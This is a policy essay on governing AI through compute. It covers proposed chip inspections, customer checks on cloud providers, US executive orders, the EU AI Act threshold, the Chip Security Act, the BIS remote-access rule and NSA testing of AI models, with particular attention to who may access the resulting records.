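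Tim Hwang was among the first researchers to suggest, in a 2018 paper, that computing power could help govern AI. Governments became seriously interested a few years later. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly because the chips might help develop weapons.

### Shavit's inspections

Export controls are blunt because training a useful model and training a dangerous one take the same hardware. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check what the chips had done, so that rival governments could agree on limits and verify them. A government could also use the scheme on its own companies. It would work as follows:

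1. Firmware, the software built into each data-centre chip, freezes the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model in its memory to the owner's storage. It also records a hash, a short fingerprint of that copy.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of who owns each one, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
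4. The owner supplies a transcript that accounts for each snapshot. A computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, reruns short stretches of the training and checks the results against the transcript and the rules.

The inspectors would learn whether the run passed without seeing the model or its training data.

They would need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. Shavit worked out the effort required for a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. He assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Finishing the run in a month would take about 1,270 of them, or one in 7,900. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run would hold at least one after a month. The number of chips to inspect each month is then:

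ln(0.10) ÷ ln(1 − 0.95/7,900) ≈ 19,000

That is roughly 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, the job would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspectors grows in proportion to the stock of chips, so a stock of 20 million would double it if nothing else changed. The calculation covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, because an early snapshot cannot show that a run later broke the rules.

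Shavit presented the scheme as a set of unsolved problems. Nobody had a secure way to detect a faked transcript, and researchers had already fooled earlier methods. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. Other chips ran climate models and similar work, which the firmware could not reliably distinguish from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. No government had adopted the scheme by January 2025, though the idea of tracking chips after their sale returned in the US bills of 2025 and 2026.

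Shavit called the inspecting side the Verifier, which could be any government or an international body. His design would hide a developer's model and data from any Verifier, but not the directory of chip owners, which every party would have to trust.

### Customer checks for cloud providers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) suggested a rule that would be much easier to introduce. Most developers rent their chips, so the US government could require cloud providers to check anyone who rents enough compute to train a leading model. Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on Chinese customers. A provider can close a cloud account at any time, but nobody can recall an exported chip.

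The provider would record a customer's directors, along with the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of the people who ultimately own it. It would ask in general terms what the compute was for and count the chip-hours, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile to the government. Signs of risk could include unclear funding or a request for far more compute than the best current models need.

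Egan and Heim modelled the scheme on bank reporting and drew lessons from its history. Banks often ignored the reporting rules until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Some customers split large transactions to stay under the threshold, as AI developers might split their projects. Egan and Heim cited the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 for its measures against such splitting but did not discuss how the same law opened bank reports to intelligence analysts.

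Egan and Heim were more specific than Shavit about who would hold the data. They wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme and work closely with the Defense Department "to ensure that national security needs are met". They argued that the checks would preserve privacy because providers already had the usage figures and would not need to look at anyone's code or data. This addresses a developer's fear of losing trade secrets well, but not a customer's fear that the Defense Department will obtain the list of names. Egan and Heim proposed no limit on sharing that list.

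President Biden ordered a version of these checks in the same month, October 2023, but only for foreign customers.

### Privacy and concentrated power

Critics had attacked the whole approach that summer. Adam Thierer argued in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, that global control of AI was unwise and unlikely to work because no major power would hold back while its adversaries pressed ahead. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reported his view that stopping unlicensed training would take "Orwellian" surveillance. In a 2023 post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he described authoritarian government control of computation as a very real existential risk and powerful AI as a hypothetical one.

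In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, was more worried about companies. He expected licensing to leave the most powerful models with a few firms, and thought the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI instead of how developers train it.

Howard also argued that governments would have to extend Shavit's monitoring from data centres to gaming computers, because developers could link these over the internet. He quoted Shavit's own statement that policing personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit was writing about the misuse of finished models, so the quotation is a little unfair, but the technical objection is serious. Shavit acknowledged that training on consumer chips might be possible, though substantially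 slower and more expensive. So far the largest developers have instead built ever bigger data centres.

Shavit and Howard both thought that ordinary people should worry about companies that own huge numbers of chips without public oversight. Shavit saw monitoring as a way to hold those companies to account, but Howard expected them to capture the regulator.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 survey by Sastry and colleagues, cited Thierer and Howard and accepted many of their concerns. It covered ideas from an international chip registry to chips that a regulator could disable remotely, and the researchers disagreed about which were desirable. They warned that governments could use control over compute to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule, and they thought that a central store of records would attract thieves.

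Most of their proposed safeguards limit how much a regulator collects. They wanted to leave ordinary computers alone, and estimated that data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of the high-end chips made in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. New technology might let a regulator learn only whether a run had complied. They also recommended reserving compute controls for harms too large to compensate afterwards, and reviewing the rules at least once a year. These safeguards are a fairly strong reply to Thierer's fear of universal surveillance.

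Sastry and colleagues said less about who should hold the data. They recommended limiting access to sensitive information and called for safeguards, in a statute if possible, on what regulators may request and from whom. Courts, inspectors general and public reports would reinforce these safeguards. They did not propose a ban on sharing data with security agencies, though a legislature could add one. They used "policymaker" to cover legislators, national-security officials and even company executives.

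Collecting less data gives some protection if the data later change hands, because no agency can obtain what nobody recorded. But even the most minimal customer checks record the customer's name, which is one of the entries a targeting officer would value most. Thierer and Howard wrote about governments and companies in general, and neither their objections nor the replies covered which part of a government should have the records. The pseudonymous blogger thedavidsj came closer to this problem in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, pointing out that whoever ran a strict system of compute control would necessarily have great power.

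### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2, he gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require two kinds of report (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). Companies working on the most capable models had to report their training plans, their security, who possessed the finished models, and the models' safety test results. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

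The reporting requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because they might help someone design a pathogen. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. A developer who trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations on 10,000 rented H100s would not have had to report anything.

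Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that lets the President demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony to make sure that industry can support national defence. He could therefore require the reports without a new law from Congress, but he needed a defence reason for collecting them.

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would require quarterly reports. Companies would report large training runs and clusters planned for the next six months, then answer BIS's questions within 30 days. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds.

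BIS justified the draft mainly by the needs of the defence industry. Makers of missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software were adopting AI, so the government had to be ready to ensure they could get American models. BIS wanted safety results partly because an unreliable model would be hard to use in military equipment. It also added a topic missing from Biden's list: "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security".

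The reports would add to the industry surveys that BIS conducts at the request of the Defense Department, the armed services and other agencies, which presumably see at least the results. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act would keep the answers confidential unless the President decided that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. This would keep them from a company's competitors, but the exception favours the defence agencies that a civilian regulator might want to keep out.

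The reporting system's legal purpose was defence from the start, so military use of its data would not be function creep. A rule limiting the data to their original purpose would still have allowed the military to read them. Like the Atomic Energy Commission, the system was under civilian management and had a defence mission.

BIS did not finalize the rule under Biden. AGORA, a database of AI policy, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*).

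### Foreign customers of American clouds

The cloud provisions of Executive Order 14110 relied on emergency powers against hacking. President Obama had used these powers in April 2015 to block hackers' property. On 19 January 2021, President Trump told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Biden's order added reporting on foreigners who train large AI models. In a message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, he justified this by citing the same hacking emergency. The sequence resembles function creep because each step built on the one before, but each president acted by public order.

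Providers would have to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the Commerce Department and identify the customer. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to keep customers' payment details and the IP addresses and times of their logins. These records could be valuable to an agency like the NSA, which could compare them with the traffic it intercepts. Biden wanted the resellers to restrict third parties' access to this information, but he set no similar restriction on the government. BIS published a draft cloud rule in January 2024 and had not completed it when Biden left office.

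### The European threshold

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, the EU's draft AI Act had no compute threshold. The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission's AI Office, a civilian body, supervises these models.

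Sastry and colleagues used an estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023. That is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. BIS acknowledged that all or virtually all models in use in 2024 fell below 10^26 operations.

The EU wrote its AI Act to protect safety and fundamental rights and excluded military AI from it, so the Commission cannot give defence as its reason for collecting a report. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential and request only the data they strictly need. These limits make military use of the reports harder to justify than under the Defense Production Act. But confidentiality is weaker than a ban on other uses, and the AI Act does not expressly ban sharing reports with intelligence services. The notification duty took effect only in August 2025, so these protections were still untested when the American order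 ended.

| Rule | Who received the data | Who else could obtain them | Limits on later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110: developers and clusters | "The Federal Government", through the Commerce Department | Other federal agencies; the order excluded none | None specific to these reports |
| BIS draft on quarterly reports, 2024 | BIS | Probably the defence and other agencies that request its surveys | Confidential, with an exception for national defence |
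| Cloud-customer provisions of the order | Commerce Department, from cloud providers | Not specified | Limits on resellers, none on the government |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | National authorities that help enforce the Act | Confidentiality; no express ban on intelligence use |

### Revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the order's reporting requirement without a vote in Congress, at a time when the largest training runs were approaching 10^26 operations.

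The revocation did not delete the answers companies had already given BIS. Section 4.2 had set no date for deleting them, and the government has not disclosed which other agencies saw them. The Defense Production Act was still in force, so BIS could send another survey without asking Congress. Trump's 2021 order on foreign cloud customers also remained in place.

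## Tracking chips and data-centre customers, 2025–2026

After Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, his administration turned to where exported chips went and whether Chinese companies were using them. In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommended that the Commerce Department and the National Security Council explore ways to verify where AI chips are. It also recommended that Commerce work with intelligence officials to enforce chip export controls around the world.

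BIS depends on tips from intelligence agencies because it has few officers abroad and smugglers relabel servers and ship them through shell companies. The White House openly made this dependence its policy. Its plan set no limits on how intelligence officials could use Commerce's records in return.

Congress and BIS then each developed a way to gather more records. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be tracked, and a BIS rule of November 2026 requires checks on the companies that rent them.

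### How a delay shows where a chip is

The best-known method of location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key its manufacturer stored inside it, and sends back the signature. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered, and measures how long the answer took. The number is different every time, so nobody can reuse an old answer.

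Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling in each direction:

(10 ms ÷ 2) × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment takes time to respond. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the estimate. A cheat can easily make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but making it seem closer would take a faster connection. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light through fibre, so a cautious inspector would allow for 1,500 km.

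A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away, or in mainland China, which is farther. But it could be in Singapore or the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor, which matters if the export licence names a specific building. An inspector can narrow the area with several servers. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the research centre CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal covers that distance and back in a third of a millisecond, so small delays in the equipment can distort the measurement.

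An area that size is too large to be useful for aiming a missile. A military analyst would learn more from the exact address in the export paperwork, although the delay check could confirm that the chips had not left the region.

The method has other limits. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not respond, and the lack of a response does not show whether it has been smuggled, stored or broken. An idle chip can respond as promptly as a busy one. Someone who managed to extract a chip's secret key could fake its location by putting the key in another computer near the server. Above all, the response does not identify the user. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia that passes every location check. Finding out what the chip is computing would require different hardware features.

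### The Chip Security Act

U.S. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* on 8 May 2025. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Licence holders would have had to promptly tell the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if they learned that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with.

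The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main requirement, which gave Commerce a year and required it to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding a revised text to the annual defence bill (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The June amendment differs from the Senate bill in several ways that matter for military access.

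| Subject | U.S. Senate bill, May 2025 | U.S. House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Location verification on every covered chip | Inspections, a trusted company's confirmation, location checks by signal delay, or another method Commerce accepts |
| Defense Department | Commerce acts "in coordination with" it when studying further mechanisms | Commerce consults it, along with State and Energy, on the main requirement, later additions and waivers |
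| Location records | Commerce may record each chip's location and current end-user | The same power, with more companies obliged to supply information |
| Confidentiality | Commerce must "prioritize confidentiality" when it adds mechanisms later | Commerce must prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it adds mechanisms later |
| Disabling chips | Commerce must study ways to alter chips that someone acquired illegally | Nothing in the text directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a geofence |
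| Checking workloads | Commerce must study it | Not mentioned |

The June amendment would give the Defense Department a weaker but broader formal role than the Senate bill did. The role would be weaker because "consultation" usually implies less agreement than "coordination". It would be broader because Commerce would consult the Defense Department from the beginning, whereas the Senate bill let Commerce impose the first location requirement alone and involved the Defense Department only in later additions. Commerce would also consult two other departments, and it would make the decision.

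Commerce would hold the location records under both texts. Reports of missing chips would go to BIS, and the Defense Department would not receive them automatically. Commerce would send its progress reports to congressional committees that deal with banking, commerce and foreign affairs. The June amendment also required the Defense Department to report to Congress every year on how the Chinese military's missile force uses AI. The department's analysts writing that report would have an obvious interest in Commerce's records.

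Neither text stops Commerce from sharing the records with them or sets a date for deleting old entries. The June amendment applies the confidentiality section of the Export Control Reform Act, the main export-control law. That section mostly protects companies' information from public disclosure, and it provides for agencies that enforce export controls to share information with each other. It therefore gives companies real protection against competitors seeing their inventory, but very little against intelligence agencies.

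The June amendment limits the purposes of chip mechanisms more tightly than the 2025 bill did. The bill directed Commerce to consider additional mechanisms that would achieve "any national security or foreign policy objective" it thought appropriate. That could have covered almost anything, including monitoring what a chip was computing for an ally's government. The purposes listed in the June amendment mostly concern smuggling, compliance with export rules and keeping American technology ahead. The list restricts what Commerce may build into chips, but the amendment sets no similar limit on how agencies may use the resulting records.

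The clause on kill switches is also weaker than a ban. It states that nothing in the amendment directs Commerce to require kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, or geofences, which stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. It does not forbid Commerce to require them, and the amendment leaves Commerce's other export-control powers intact. Still, dropping the study of how to alter smuggled chips was a substantial change, and foreign customers had good reason to want it.

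Supporters see tracking as a way to sell more chips abroad safely. According to the Senate bill, easier detection of smuggling would allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants the government to know which country every exported chip goes to. BIS now relies heavily on what exporters and buyers tell it, and a buyer who intends to smuggle chips will lie.

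Rehman, who stresses having no legal training, thinks the House committee's version is too weak because it lets Commerce choose periodic inspections, and a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips back for the day. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long for such fast-changing technology. An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible.

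The wider choice of methods answers part of the industry's objection and also affects who holds the data. If a company inspects its own stock and certifies that nothing is missing, Commerce may need only the certificate. If the company uses delay-based checks, someone has to run the trusted servers and store the results. The amendment does not specify who, so a chip company, a contractor or a government agency could do it, and the operator could be changed later without another vote.

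On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill, which was the last approval the negotiators needed. People familiar with the talks said the Act had changed very little and that the full bill could appear within days. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, but Congress has passed one every year for the last half century.

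Eastland described a requirement for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that negotiators kept the choice of methods. Military access will depend more on the exact wording on records, confidentiality and the Defense Department's role than on whether Commerce chooses inspections or signals. The Act is part of a bill thousands of pages long, so few legislators are likely to study that wording before they vote.

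### The November rule on remote access

Tracking chips does not prevent Chinese companies from renting them. In *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, ChinaTalk estimates that overseas data centres provide about a fifth of China's AI compute and about a third of the compute it could use to train its most advanced models. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative because nobody has a full list of who rents what.

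The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides more than a certain amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, such as Russia and Iran. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these countries.

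The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 = 15,840 units per chip
12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

The number is lower for newer chips, at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced models, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

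This is a small cluster. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than three years to complete the example run from the beginning of the report, which took 10,000 chips 90 days. The Biden order's reporting duty for computing clusters started at about 130 times this size. The low threshold makes it hard for a Chinese developer to train a leading model without exceeding it, but the rule also affects many ordinary commercial customers.

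Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule does not cover customers of data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

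The rule concerns Chinese-owned customers, but it affects records on every customer, because a data centre cannot show that it has no Chinese-owned customers without finding out who owns all of them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters must obtain enough information about the data centre's customer checks, including information on indirect ownership and control, and be able to provide it. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about a prohibited use.

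The duty also continues after the sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already in a data centre can come under the rule if the operator later rents them to Chinese companies. A single check on delivery would miss this, so a careful operator will have to keep its ownership records up to date.

These customer records fill the main gap in the Chip Security Act's register. In export control, the "end-user" of a chip is often the company that runs the data centre, so its customers would not appear in the register. With both sets of records, BIS could find out where the chips are, who operates them, who rents them and roughly how much capacity the Chinese-owned customers have. This is most of what a military analyst would want from a compute register, except the size and content of individual training runs.

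For now, each data centre keeps its own customer files, each exporter keeps the information it obtained, and BIS can ask to see these records. An intelligence agency that wanted a list of everyone renting chips in Malaysia would first have to persuade BIS to collect it. This is a useful obstacle, but the rule does not stop BIS from collecting the files routinely. BIS already receives some information through licence applications and the monthly reports described below.

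Licence applications are probably the most direct way for information about data-centre customers to reach the Defense Department, whose officials normally review the applications with officials from State and Energy. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year because of the rule. A data centre that applies for permission to serve a Chinese company will have to describe that company, and the Defense Department will see the description. This is lawful and helps the department judge military risk, as it is supposed to do, but the reviewers will also learn about companies that turn out to pose no risk.

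Most of the customers in these files are foreign companies, so the Privacy Act and the restrictions on FBI searches give them little protection. A customer list from a foreign data centre could also help the NSA choose which companies' communications to collect. Outsiders cannot know whether anyone has used the files this way, and the rule is only weeks old.

### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations on how unusual this is: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

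The law firm WilmerHale took the wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue the rule. Critics had accused the Commerce Department's leadership of delaying action against smuggling. The pressure increased when the New York Times reported on a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Rush Doshi, who advised President Biden on China, believes the controversy led to the rule.

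BIS lost control over the substance of its own rule but remained responsible for running it. The change required no law or reorganisation. It was not a military takeover, since neither the Treasury nor the National Security Council is an intelligence agency, but the council, which coordinates policy for the President, includes military and intelligence chiefs in its meetings. A President who thinks a civilian compute regulator is too slow could do the same again, and could choose the Defense Department to write the next rule.

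The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House passed the bill in January 2026. Nvidia has asked Congress to authorise the new rule by statute. A statute would also let Congress decide who may see the customer records, a decision the rule leaves largely to officials.

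### The case for the rule and the case against it

The scale of the rentals is the strongest evidence for the rule. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents that came online between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. It estimates that each additional 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay the country's most advanced computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. This estimate covers only chips, and Chinese developers may partly compensate by copying American models or using their chips more efficiently.

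The rule's effect depends on enforcement. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, and one large customer of the Johor data centres is probably TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which runs enormous recommendation systems. The same chips can train a language model, so BIS could verify the exemption only by looking more closely at what customers do with them. A strict regulator would therefore have a reason to ask for much more data than the rule now requires.

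The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of the server company International Computer Concepts said honest Malaysian customers who had passed every background check now faced another layer of compliance. He supported extra safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region".

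China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far and threatened countermeasures. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had used for years. The public argument has mostly been about whether the controls will work and what they will cost, and much less about who may read the customer files that companies create.

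### Backdoors and hidden trackers

The proposal to track exported chips damaged trust before any tracking was required. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk of "backdoors", or hidden ways to gain access, in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, but it published no technical evidence that the H20 had such features.

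In August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips had backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that they should never have them. He compared such features to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the NSA designed in the 1990s so that the government could use stored keys to decode conversations. He argued that hackers would eventually find any backdoor, whoever it was built for. This argument applies strongly to kill switches, but much less to a chip that only signs a number and returns it.

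That same month Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Officials hid some trackers in the packaging and others inside the servers. Police have long used trackers to follow suspicious goods, and these were aimed at particular shipments. The trackers were separate from the chips, so they did not contradict Nvidia's denial, but a foreign buyer who found one inside a server might not care about that distinction.

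The buyer's position resembles Iraq's with UNSCOM's relay stations. The shipment trackers seem to have done far less harm than the hidden antennas, since they only showed where a box was. But they make it harder for the United States to persuade other countries that an official tracking feature will report only a chip's location.

The commercial damage is difficult to measure. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, but they also wanted to help Chinese manufacturers and might have discouraged these purchases anyway. American export limits also reduced sales. The accusation was useful to China whether or not its officials believed it, and the tracking proposals made it more plausible.

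### Nvidia's own tracking software

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, argued in May 2025 that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Later that year, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a program that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system works. The operator installs an open-source program on its servers. The program reads information about the chips without changing anything and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026)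 reports that the system uses communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be.

At first, operators could choose whether to use the software. On 30 November 2026, days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They will be able to use the results to show BIS where their chips are. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also announced a new team for national security and global intelligence, and said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

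More than 100,000 chips were already using the software. That is only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted, though the new requirement should raise the share considerably. The software works best on chips whose owners cooperate. A smuggler would disconnect the chips, and Nvidia or BIS would then have to investigate why they had stopped sending data.

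Fleet Intelligence is consistent with Nvidia's promise of no backdoors, because the operator knows about the program and can read its code. But the operator cannot see what happens to the information after it reaches Nvidia, which was also the problem in SHAMROCK. Nvidia also has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the US government.

Customers have some bargaining power over this, but probably not much while Nvidia's chips are in such demand. Rudometkin said his company would gladly promise to install the software if that helped its customers get approval for chips. A neocloud in Malaysia could ask Nvidia for a contract promising that location data would go only to BIS and only for export audits. A contract cannot protect the data from a lawful government order, so the promise would be easier to enforce if Congress wrote the same limit into the Chip Security Act.

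## The NSA's role in testing AI models, 2026

The Commerce Department remained in charge of chip and customer records in 2026, but it lost some of its role in testing AI models to the NSA. Testing differs from tracking compute because a tester runs a model to see what it can do, such as break into a computer, and doesn't need to know where the chips are or who rents them. Still, this is the closest recent case of an AI oversight task moving from a civilian agency towards an intelligence agency.

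### The civilian tester

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre inside NIST, had a strong claim to the work of testing AI models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it the lead in assessing models that bear on national security, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It checked whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, which they renegotiated, so CAISI could now examine models from all the leading American developers. Gold (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

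CAISI was also easy to push aside because no statute established it, its agreements were voluntary, and it had far less staff and computing power than the companies it tested. In April the White House had forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The Washington Post reported that officials disliked his earlier work for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military uses of AI. Chris Fall replaced him.

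That same month Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. Officials who had favoured light regulation began to discuss a formal review of new models. Later in May the announcement of CAISI's new agreements disappeared from the government's website, ARY News reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

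### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, 60 days to set up the following process:

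1. The government develops a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can carry out or assist hacking.
2. It sets a threshold on that benchmark. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
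5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The Commerce Department has a small part in this.

| Decision | Who makes it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the benchmark and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, and Commerce through NIST |
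| What counts as a covered frontier model | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director, and other defence officials as appropriate |
| Whether to submit a model | The developer | Nobody |
| Which partners get early access | The developer and "the Federal Government" | Not specified |

NIST has input on the test's design, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it about the result. Even under Reagan's 1984 directive on computer security, NIST's predecessor still issued the standards after the NSA reviewed them.

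The order is somewhat unclear about how much the NSA's director decides. It assigns "such a determination" to the director immediately after a clause about setting the threshold, so it could be read narrowly to mean that the director sets the threshold and others apply it. Most commentators have read it as also letting the director rule on individual models.

The threshold is based on a model's hacking ability rather than its training compute. Anyone who knows the size of a training run can calculate whether it exceeded 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. But the hacking test is secret, so developers have to ask the government whether a model meets the threshold and can't check the answer themselves.

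Supporters of Section 3 often note that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. This does not amount to a ban on licensing, because officials can still use their powers under other laws. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The suspension was apparently part of an export-control dispute that also caused parts of the NSA to lose access to an Anthropic model for a time.

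The order's most important protection for developers is that access to their models is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. A requirement on use could limit the purposes for which the NSA may use a submitted model, for example by allowing testing but not hacking. The order leaves the content of these requirements to the framework.

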